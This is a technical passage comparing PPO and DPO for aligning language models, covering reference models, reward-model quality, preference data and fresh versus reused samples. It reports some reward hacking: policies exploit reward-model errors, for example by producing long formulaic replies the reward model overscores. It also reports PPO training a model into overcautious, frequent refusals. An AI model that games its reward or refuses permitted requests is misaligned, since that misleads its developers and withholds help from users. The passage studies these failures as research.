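With a moving-average reference, the program replaces the reference model's weights after each update with a weighted average of their old values and the policy's current weights. If the policy's weight is 1%, the reference closes half of its distance to a stationary policy in about 69 updates. The KL penalty then discourages fast changes to the policy but lets it move far from the SFT model over time.

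Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that a policy learning a difficult task may need to move far from the SFT model, and a fixed reference penalizes it more the further it moves.

The change also gives PPO a different objective from the one it shares with DPO. With a fixed reference, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r / β) and rescales them. Suppose that PPO reaches this optimum, and the researchers then make the resulting policy the new reference and start again. The second optimum multiplies the original probabilities by

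exp(r / β) · exp(r / β) = exp(r / (β/2))

Two complete rounds produce the same policy as a single run with half the β. After k complete rounds, the effective β is β/k, so the penalty for leaving the SFT model weakens as training goes on. A moving average does this gradually, and real runs don't reach the optimum at each stage, but the penalty still weakens.

Letting the policy move further from the SFT model is less risky when the reward comes from tests than from a learned reward model. A program that passes good tests is correct however far the policy has moved, but a learned reward can be badly wrong for unusual replies. This fits the ablation, where the moving reference helped on all three levels of APPS and did almost nothing in dialogue.

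In Zheng and colleagues' dialogue runs, a looser KL penalty led to higher rewards and more drift from the SFT model, but higher rewards didn't mean better replies. Under ordinary PPO, the loss converged and the reward kept rising, while human raters and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement. The model had settled into long replies with a fixed pattern that the reward model scored too highly. Of the constraints they compared, only penalties on KL or on the loss of variety in the model's output kept training stable for long. They therefore advised keeping the policy close to the SFT model for dialogue, whereas a moving reference allows it to move further away.

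Xu and colleagues tried four values of β on APPS with the 13B model, which partly shows whether a moving reference has any effect that a smaller β wouldn't. They report the average pass@5 over all test problems.

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |

The result at β = 0.1 matches the main 13B result, so these runs presumably used the moving reference too. The 13B SFT model's average works out at 12.7%, which means PPO without a KL penalty hardly improved on it. Removing the penalty leaves the policy completely free to move away from the SFT model, so that freedom can't be the whole benefit of a moving reference. Limiting fast changes seems to help as well, and a moving reference does this while letting the policy move further from the SFT model. A fixed reference with a smaller β might have gained as much, but this was not tested.

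Whether training needs a reference model may depend on the rest of the setup. *Magistral* dropped the KL penalty because the policy moved far from its starting point anyway and keeping the reference model in memory took a lot of resources. Mistral's larger model still went from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. Its rewards came mainly from checking answers and running tests, and its batches had thousands of responses.

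### Could DPO use a moving reference too?

DPO can also use a moving reference model. The iterative DPO of Xu and colleagues already does a version of this, since each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. By the calculation above, four rounds with the same reward could reduce the effective β to a quarter of its nominal value. Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed updating the reference during DPO training in *Learn Your Reference Model* (2024). In the comparisons with PPO, ordinary DPO used a fixed reference, so PPO had an option that ordinary DPO didn't.

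A moving reference model might not help DPO on code. When the reference catches up with the policy, both log-ratios in DPO's loss return towards zero and the loss rises back towards 0.69, even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. DPO then keeps widening the margin on the same pairs. If the pairs are old and the model has already drifted too far, as probably happened on CodeContests, this could make the damage worse. This is less of a concern when each round uses fresh pairs.

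PPO was ahead on APPS even without a moving reference model. With large batches, normalized advantages and a fixed reference, it solved 42.3% of the introductory problems, 8 points more than iterative DPO.

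## Does a better reward model explain PPO's lead?

A better reward model explains only part of PPO's lead over DPO, and the smaller part on the main benchmark comparison. Ivison and colleagues trained both methods on the same preference pairs. On their best dataset, PPO led by 1.2 points with a reward model the same size as the policy, and a reward model five times larger added another 0.6. Changing the preference data made a much bigger difference than switching to PPO or enlarging the reward model.

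### The same labelled pairs for both methods

The starting point was Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on a broad mix of instructions. The researchers trained it with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets:

- UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses from many models on several aspects, such as helpfulness and truthfulness
- Nectar, another synthetic dataset
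- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human comparisons
- Chatbot Arena, votes from people who compared two chatbots online
- StackExchange, pairs of answers ranked by the site's users

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and used 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena. DPO trained on the same pairs as PPO's 13B reward model. PPO then generated new responses to the prompts from those pairs, which gave it extra text to learn from but no extra labels.

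The researchers tuned both methods in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, settling on β = 0.01 and three epochs for DPO, and β = 0.05 and one epoch for PPO. Their PPO normalized advantages, but it used batches of 64 and a fixed reference model, so it lacked two of the three settings that Xu and colleagues recommended. Larger prompt batches made training faster but slightly lowered the score. PPO's lead here therefore didn't come from large batches or a moving reference.

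Eleven benchmarks tested the models on six kinds of skill, and the overall score is the average of the six skill scores. Most of these benchmarks check whether an answer is right, a program works or a refusal is appropriate, not which response people prefer, so the results may differ from win rates.

### A small lead with an uneven pattern

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

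| Dataset | Coding | Safety | Reasoning | Instruction following | Factuality | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | +0.5 | +12.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | −0.7 | +5.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −8.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
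| Mean | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

Ivison and colleagues call PPO's mean lead of 0.7 points statistically significant (p < 0.05). A paired t-test on the five averages gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the claim narrowly holds. The evidence for any single dataset is weaker. The same PPO set-up scored 62.2 on UltraFeedback in the main results and 61.7 in an appendix, which suggests that repeating a run can move the average by half a point.

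PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe, DPO more so. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other, and DPO was slightly safer on three. Most of PPO's reasoning lead comes from Nectar. Coding is the only skill in which PPO led on every dataset. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding, while DPO averaged 43.5 and PPO 46.4, so over half of PPO's lead comes from DPO making the model worse.

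On Nectar, DPO seems to have changed the model more than PPO did. DPO raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 68.1 and cut coding from 45.1 to 39.0, while PPO raised truthfulness only to 60.1 and left coding almost unchanged. DPO's β was a fifth of PPO's, and DPO went through the data three times. Some of the differences between skills may therefore reflect how far each model moved from the SFT model rather than which method trained it.

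The near-tie on HH-RLHF doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Xu and colleagues, whose human raters clearly preferred PPO's replies on that dataset. A model can write replies that people like better without solving more mathematics problems or passing more coding tests. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 chooses between responses, Ivison and colleagues found PPO ahead by an average of 3.4 points. The higher scores came with drawbacks. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, described the PPO models in his newsletter, Interconnects, as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores.

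The researchers also noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, even without examples. They suggest this as one reason PPO scored better on reasoning.

### The choice of preference data mattered more

Before comparing the algorithms, Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5, with a later release of Chatbot Arena data, to 61.0, with UltraFeedback. The SFT model had scored 56.8 before this training, so DPO on some datasets lowered the score. Across the five datasets used to compare DPO with PPO, the best and worst scores differed by 6.3 points for both methods, about nine times the average gap between the methods.

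Even changing how GPT-4's ratings were converted into preference pairs had as much effect as switching to PPO. DPO scored 60.3 when the researchers picked the preferred response in UltraFeedback by its overall rating, and 61.0 when they picked it by the average of its ratings for separate aspects.

More data didn't necessarily help. DPO scored 58.0 when trained on the 9,270 pairs in HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset with ratings for separate aspects, and 58.1 when trained on the 158,530 pairs in the full HH-RLHF dataset. Response quality also made little difference. With 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, DPO scored 57.3 when the preferred responses came from the strongest models and 57.5 when they came from the weakest. The researchers concluded that the labels mattered more than the responses themselves.

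A team that has a working DPO set-up and mediocre data would therefore usually gain more from better data than from PPO.

### Enlarging and retraining the reward model

To see how much PPO could gain from a better reward model, the researchers trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mix of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. The policy stayed at 13 billion parameters, and PPO used the UltraFeedback prompts throughout.

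They tested each reward model directly in two ways. The first was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The second was best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model was used to choose one of 16 answers from the SFT model. The table shows the best-of-16 results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which the SFT model scored 46.0%.

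| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5% | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 60.5% | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0% | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 67.5% | 51.5% | 61.8 |

PPO's best result on UltraFeedback was 1.8 points above DPO's 61.0. PPO had two-thirds of that lead with the 13B reward model, which started from a model the same size as the policy and was trained on the same pairs as DPO.

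The 70B reward model raised the GSM8K score from 53% to 58% and changed little else. GSM8K is one of two reasoning benchmarks, and reasoning is one of six skills, so those 5 points account for about 0.4 of the 0.6-point gain in the overall average. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the bigger reward model helped on some benchmarks but "not reliably".

The 70B runs also used a lower KL coefficient, 0.0325 instead of 0.05. Ivison and colleagues chose it because the best value depended on the reward model. As they lowered the coefficient, the overall score fell sharply with the 13B reward model but fell much less with the 70B one. A weak reward model has more errors for the policy to exploit when the KL penalty is looser. Using a suitable coefficient for each reward model is fair, but the 0.6-point difference then reflects both the larger reward model and the looser penalty.

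*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found a similar split between tasks when it ran PPO with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The larger reward model gave better results on mathematics, science and coding problems, but the smaller one gave clearly better results on AlignBench, which tests general helpfulness in Chinese. The researchers suspected that the larger model had fitted noise in the human preferences.

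This pattern makes sense if a large reward model mainly contributes knowledge from its pretraining. A 70B model is better than a smaller one at telling whether a mathematical argument is right, even if few preference pairs concern mathematics, but it has no such advantage in predicting which of two decent replies a labeller happened to prefer.

### Why accuracy may not carry over to the policy

The 13B reward model trained on mixed data scored almost 19 points higher on RewardBench than the 13B model trained on UltraFeedback, yet PPO did slightly worse with the mixed-data model.

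Part of the explanation is that the better reward model improved most on safety, where the policy had little to gain. Its RewardBench safety score rose from 52.2 to 85.9, but the policy already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks before PPO began.

A second problem is that benchmarks test a reward model on fixed responses, while PPO keeps changing the responses being scored. A reward model can therefore recognize good answers at the start of training without PPO producing a policy that writes them. For example, the 70B reward model trained on mixed data was the best of the four at picking correct GSM8K answers from the SFT model's samples, at 67.5%, but the policy trained against it with PPO scored only 51.5%.

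Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. The exact solution of PPO's objective multiplies a response's probability by exp(r / β). Suppose one reward model always scores the correct answer higher than the wrong one, but only by 0.01. With β at 0.05, the odds of the correct answer rise by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.2. A less accurate reward model with a gap of 0.2 on a pair it ranks correctly would raise the odds by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A lower β can compensate if the scores are too close together on all prompts, but not if they are too close only on certain ones, such as mathematics problems.

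According to the summary in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores across the policy's responses to a prompt affect training.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger version of the Tülu experiment. They built a harder benchmark, in which the reward model has to find the one correct response among four, and ran PPO with 17 reward models. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2. It scored 54.1 before preference training and 60.3 after DPO. PPO with poor reward models scored lower than DPO. With suitable reward models, whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, PPO levelled off at about the same score as DPO. The best PPO model scored higher than the DPO model, but the researchers had picked the best checkpoint across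 various settings for each reward model.

Two kinds of mismatch hurt PPO much more than losing a few points of reward model accuracy. PPO did markedly worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. It also did worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. But the benchmark score was a good guide to results in best-of-16 sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Best-of-N sampling only chooses among responses from an unchanged model, so it never pushes that model towards text the reward model scores inaccurately.

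The mismatch in model lineage can't explain the original Tülu 2 results, because Ivison and colleagues built all four reward models from Tülu 2. The mismatch in prompts may have had a small effect. All of PPO's prompts came from UltraFeedback, but less than a quarter of the mixed reward data did.

Other studies disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found accuracy among the best predictors, and the benchmark built on such measures correlated at 0.77 with those results. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark, where the reward models all scored between 73% and 76%, correlated at only 0.37 with results after training. A measure that also checked the reasons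 each model gave for its verdict correlated at 0.95.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. Accuracy can separate bad reward models from adequate ones, but the plateau Malik and colleagues found suggests that it is of little use for ranking the adequate ones. A correlation computed within a 3-point range will naturally be weak. The claim that higher accuracy makes training worse goes further, and a recent study of DPO gives it some support.

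*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges of short stories in online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs of outputs from the current policy. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a fixed 32-billion-parameter evaluator on human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from that evaluator. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

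The ranking of the judges is less certain than the count suggests. The evaluator also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have shared preferences with the immediate judges. When a different model compared the two sets of stories, the immediate judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

### PPO can learn from prompts without labels

A reward model lets PPO train on unlabelled prompts, which ordinary DPO can't do. Ivison and colleagues tested whether this helped with mathematics by running PPO on questions from GSM8K's training set, on mathematics prompts from other collections, and on 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts.

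With the GSM8K questions as prompts and a 70B reward model, PPO raised the policy's score from 46% to 62%, 4 points higher than with the full set of UltraFeedback prompts. The training used none of GSM8K's answers. But with the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse with either set of mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. Targeted prompts are only useful if the reward model can score the responses accurately.

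Mathematics and coding prompts did not help train a general assistant. The researchers replaced some of UltraFeedback's prompts with them, keeping the total at 60,908, and repeated PPO with all four reward models. The overall average fell each time, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. UltraFeedback was already varied, so the new prompts mostly displaced useful ones.

On Llama 3 8B, the same change was a disaster.

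| Llama 3 8B model | Reasoning | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 40.6 | 58.9 |

With mixed prompts, the average fell by 6.9 points, to below the SFT model's. Truthfulness dropped by more than 10 points and reasoning by 20, even though the added prompts were meant to improve reasoning.

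The researchers don't explain this collapse, but NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem with GRPO. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Including mathematics prompts in the stage that used the reward model lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points. NVIDIA therefore limited that stage to prompts the reward model had trained on, and moved mathematics and code to later stages where a program could check the answers.

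The remaining Llama 3 results support the main finding. PPO beat DPO by 0.8 points with an 8B reward model and by 1.7 with a 70B one, so the larger reward model accounted for about half of the 1.7-point lead. One sentence in the paper lists "DPO performing better than PPO" among the trends that carried over to Llama 3, but this is presumably a mistake, because the table and the Llama 2 experiments both show the reverse.

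Lambert wrote in Interconnects that early attempts to use PPO on other base models had been less successful than on Llama 2. In *Tulu 3* (2024), his institute's next project, PPO scored slightly below DPO when the team ran it with little tuning.

### Training longer, and what PPO costs

Even with a better reward model, PPO has to be stopped at the right time. Ivison and colleagues continued their best run, which used the 70B reward model, for three epochs. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but the GSM8K score peaked after one epoch. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after half an epoch. In other runs, training for more than one epoch sometimes made the model collapse.

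Lowering the penalty β had much the same effect as training for longer. The AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at the lowest β, while the GSM8K score fell. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's ratings and AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge, so optimizing harder for the reward model also raises the AlpacaEval score. A team that evaluated its models only with AlpacaEval would train too long and set β too low.

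On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days with a 13B reward model, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, while DPO took 9 hours. *Tulu 3* reported a similar difference, with PPO taking about 28 hours on two machines and DPO taking 4 hours on one, or 14 times the machine time for PPO. Most of PPO's time goes to generating responses, which took more than 95% of training time in the Tülu 2 runs.

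The extra computing time matters for the comparison because the researchers shortened three of the datasets to reduce it. They had also run DPO on the full versions.

| Dataset | Pairs in the full dataset | DPO, full dataset | PPO, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.7 |

DPO trained on all the data did better than PPO trained on the shortened version in every case. If DPO's training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, it would need about 27 hours for all of Nectar and 74 for StackExchange, still less than PPO's 82 hours for the shortened version. PPO might also have improved with more pairs, so this doesn't show that DPO is the better algorithm. But for a team with plenty of labelled data and a fixed computing budget, DPO could easily have been the better choice. On UltraFeedback,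 the best dataset, PPO had all the data and still won.

### An extra resource that DPO lacked

Advantage normalization is an implementation detail, since it takes almost no compute and adds no information. A 70B reward model trained on the same labelled pairs as DPO does add information, because it draws on what a model five times the policy's size learned in pretraining. The larger model raises developers' training costs but not the cost of running the finished policy, which still has 13 billion parameters.

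The right comparison for testing the algorithms is therefore 62.2 to 61.0, with a reward model no larger than the policy. The 62.8 result is relevant to the equally reasonable question of what a team can achieve with a strong reward model, which ordinary DPO, unlike PPO, has no natural way to use.

Iterative and online forms of DPO can use a reward model too. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with online DPO and judges of several sizes. With judges that answered immediately, the policy's rating rose from 1467 with a 4B judge to 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. On the usual Elo scale, this means the policy trained with the 14B judge would beat the one trained with the 4B judge in about 72% of comparisons. These ratings come from the same learned evaluator as before and cover only creative writing, but they show that a judge larger than the policy can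 also help DPO.

The equal-sized comparison also doesn't explain where the remaining 1.2 points came from. PPO still had a separate reward model, which may rank responses more accurately than DPO's implicit one, as Huang and colleagues found for summaries. PPO also trained on its own new responses. In July 2024, Lambert summed up the team's experience in *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO* as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

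## Does PPO win because of the algorithm or because it trains on fresh samples?

On most tasks, PPO's advantage over DPO seems to come more from fresh samples than from the algorithm. In mathematics and chat, DPO does about as well as reinforcement learning once it trains on recent responses from the current model. In summarization, fresh samples close at least half of the gap. Programming is the main exception, although the DPO runs there used a mixture of fresh and old programs.

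Xu and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that DPO's loss is itself at fault because it permits bad solutions that PPO rules out. If they were right, DPO would have this weakness even with perfect optimization.

### A theorem about DPO's solutions

According to the theorem, DPO can produce every policy that PPO can, plus some that PPO can't. "PPO" here means an ideal version that fits a reward model to the preference pairs as well as possible and then finds the policy that exactly maximizes reward minus the KL penalty.

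The first half follows from DPO's derivation, which shows that if a reward model minimizes its own loss, the best policy for that reward model also minimizes DPO's loss.

To show that DPO has extra solutions, Xu and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which y₁ beat y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
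| A possible DPO policy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0 and a > 0. DPO can therefore put 90% of the probability on y₃, a response that appears in no comparison. PPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, so y₃, whose reference probability is zero, stays at zero.

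### Giving the third response a 1% chance

The example works only if that probability is zero. A language model normally gives every string a probability above zero, and Rafailov and colleagues assumed this when they derived DPO. The example therefore breaks one of the conditions under which DPO and PPO are equivalent.

Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and β is 0.1. The data don't cover y₃, so the reward model has to extrapolate its score. If it wrongly scores y₃ 1 above y₁, the policy that maximizes PPO's objective multiplies the odds of y₃ against y₁ by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, raising them from 1:50 to about 440:1. That policy puts over 99% of its probability on y₃, which is worse than the DPO policy in the table.

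A smaller error in the reward model would lead PPO to almost exactly the same policy as that DPO policy. If the reward model scores y₃ 0.61 above y₁ and gives y₂ a very low score, PPO's best policy assigns probabilities of about 0.1 to y₁, 0 to y₂ and 0.9 to y₃.

The same reasoning applies whenever all reference probabilities are above zero. Any DPO solution then has an implicit reward that fits the preference pairs as well as possible. A sufficiently flexible reward model could learn the same reward, and PPO would then arrive at the same policy. Apart from limiting cases with infinite rewards, PPO and DPO therefore have the same solutions, so PPO's are not a proper subset of DPO's.

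The KL penalty protects PPO if β is large enough relative to the reward model's errors. With β at 1, the same scoring error would leave y₃ with a probability of at most about 5%. But Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their experiments, and other groups used lower values.

Their safety experiments include a real example of PPO exploiting a gap in the data. When they removed every pair with two safe or two unsafe replies, the reward model could learn only to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. PPO then trained the model to be overly cautious and refuse often, since a refusal is always safe. Its helpfulness score fell from 1.69 to −8.04, while DPO scored −2.86 on the same filtered data.

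### What survives of the argument

Although the ideal versions have the same solutions, real training runs can differ in the way Xu and colleagues describe. DPO's loss on a fixed set of pairs has no term for y₃, so if an update makes y₃ more likely, nothing in the loss directly pushes it back down. With PPO, the policy then samples y₃ more often, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty counts against it. If the reward model scored y₃ the same as y₁, PPO's best policy would give y₃ a probability of no more than about 2%.

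PPO therefore has a safeguard that ordinary DPO lacks, but the safeguard works only if the reward model is roughly accurate on responses outside the data.

Incomplete optimization can also protect PPO from errors in the reward model. A response with a 1% chance appears about five times in a batch of 512, but one with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not appear in a million samples unless training first makes it more likely. PPO can't learn to exploit the reward model's error on a response it never samples, even if the exact optimum would give that response nearly all the probability.

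Xu and colleagues showed the difference in a small artificial task with eight prompts, eight responses and a preference dataset that left out many pairs. DPO and the reward model both overrated some of the missing responses. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept them unlikely and found the best policy. This confirms that the mechanism can operate, but a task with only 64 combinations of prompt and response gives little evidence of how often it matters in language models.

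Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found this effect in one language-model experiment but not in another. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, so probability moved to responses outside the pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback data, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They think this was because UltraFeedback pairs often contrast responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the larger model had enough capacity to separate them.

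### Does PPO cope better with poor data coverage?

Xu and colleagues also changed the reference model to see how each method handled data unlike the model's own output. On APPS, they replaced the fine-tuned 13B Code Llama with the pretrained version, whose output was less like the training programs. DPO's average pass@5 fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

This shows how badly DPO can fail when the model and the data don't match, but it isn't a fair test of PPO's robustness. PPO training ran the test cases on the model's own programs and used no preference pairs, so the same mismatch couldn't occur.

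Their dialogue data are a better test because PPO's reward model and DPO both learned from preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on the full HH-RLHF dataset and then on one subset of the helpfulness data.

| Training data | SFT model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.718 |
| Helpfulness subset | 0.532 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

On the subset, DPO kept about 14% of its improvement over the SFT model and PPO about 38%. PPO held up better but still lost most of its gain. Writing new responses didn't make up for the missing comparisons, since the reward model that scored those responses had learned from the same narrow data. (The subset was also smaller, so the drop isn't due to coverage alone.)

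### The same loss with different samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh samples by using the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. IPO is closely related to DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the log-ratios of the two responses grows, whereas IPO penalizes the squared distance between that margin and a fixed target.

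The offline version trained on the dataset's own pairs. In the online version, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better one. The researchers left out PPO because it isn't clear how to run it offline, and because IPO avoids the added complexity of a value model.

The researchers tested online and offline training on Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and chatbot comparisons. A separate preference model, treated as ground truth, compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline. Online training generally won more often at the same KL distance, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summaries and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain online training's advantage, because the researchers pooled results from many settings for offline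 training and used just one for online training.

Fresh samples can therefore produce a clear advantage without clipping, a value model or any other part of PPO. The online version also used no extra human labels, because its preference model learned from the same pairs as the offline version.

Tang and colleagues then tested several possible reasons for the gap. Neither the wider variety of the online responses nor the lower quality of the offline ones convincingly explained it by itself. The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Offline training did improve when the pairs came from a model close to the SFT model, a setup that resembles the first stage of online training.

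Their oddest finding was that offline policies were better than online policies at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at generating responses. This makes it hard to attribute DPO's weaker results simply to a less accurate implicit reward. A policy can rank a fixed set of responses well and still generate responses quite unlike them.

### When does freshness matter?

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples matter most when the best responses are ones the starting model rarely writes. They used response length as the true reward, so they could check whether training was achieving its goal, and set up three tasks:

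- **Short responses:** The shorter the response, the better. The preference pairs came from the SFT model.
- **Average responses:** The best response was close to the average length in the dataset, which the SFT model already tended to produce.
- **Short responses with skewed data:** Shorter was again better, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the data to much shorter lengths, so the pairs no longer looked like the SFT model's output.

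They trained PPO with mini-batches of 64 responses and varied how many responses the model generated in each round of sampling, from 64 to 256. Larger rounds meant more updates used old samples. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results in both short-response tasks, with larger differences on the skewed data. Freshness barely mattered in the task that used average-length responses.

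Xu and colleagues' recommendation of large batches doesn't contradict Tajwar and colleagues' results. Tajwar and colleagues held the mini-batch size fixed, so a bigger batch only made the samples older, without giving each update more data.

PPO's algorithm did help it reuse samples. It performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because clipping limits the influence of samples that no longer match the policy. A method that imitated its own best samples improved with two updates per sample but got worse with too many. Reusing samples is useful when generating text takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't mean PPO will reach a better final result.

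The researchers then gave DPO fresh samples too. The current model wrote several responses to each prompt, a learned reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. In both short-response tasks, this on-policy DPO beat offline DPO, and it also learned faster than PPO and ended with a better policy. In the average-length task, all the methods performed similarly.

Their explanation is that DPO's loss gets a stronger and less noisy signal from a given set of samples than PPO does, but they add that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO. Length is an unusually simple reward, and four of the six people who wrote the original DPO paper also worked on this study, so an independent test on realistic tasks is stronger evidence.

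### A better labeller can look like a better algorithm

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-XS with online DPO. At each step, the model wrote two responses to every prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose the better one. Offline DPO instead trained on existing human preference pairs. Human raters then compared the results.

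| Task | Preferred online DPO | Tie | Preferred offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

These margins are enormous, but online DPO had a new labeller as well as fresh samples. To see how much the labeller mattered, the researchers repeated the summarization experiment with smaller versions of PaLM 2 as the labeller. The table gives online DPO's win rates, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro. "RLHF" is their reinforcement learning baseline, which uses a reward model trained on the human pairs.

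| Labeller | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% | 87.5% |

With a labeller the same size as the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO. Human raters saw less difference, giving online DPO an average score of 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. Fresh samples labelled by a weak model were no better than old samples labelled by people, so much of online DPO's original margin must have come from PaLM 2-L's judgments.

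Guo and colleagues also compared DPO with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a reward model on an AI's judgments and then uses it for reinforcement learning. Given a choice of four summaries, human raters picked online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO again had the advantage of using PaLM 2-L's judgments directly.

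In a fairer test, the researchers gave online DPO the same reward model as RLAIF, and it still performed better. So DPO's loss did better than reinforcement learning when both had fresh samples and the same source of reward. But this version won less than 30% of comparisons with the online DPO that used PaLM 2-L directly.

This result warrants some caution because the reinforcement learning runs followed an earlier RLAIF paper's recipe and may not represent a well-tuned PPO. The 2023 DPO experiments had the same problem.

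### Online DPO and GRPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the age of DPO's samples. They started with two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using one to write responses and training the other. They updated the writing copy to match the trained one after every training step in online DPO, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO.

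This tests the effect of fresh samples more cleanly than comparing DPO on an old human dataset with DPO on new AI labels, because even the offline version trained on responses from its own starting model, and the labels came from the same source throughout.

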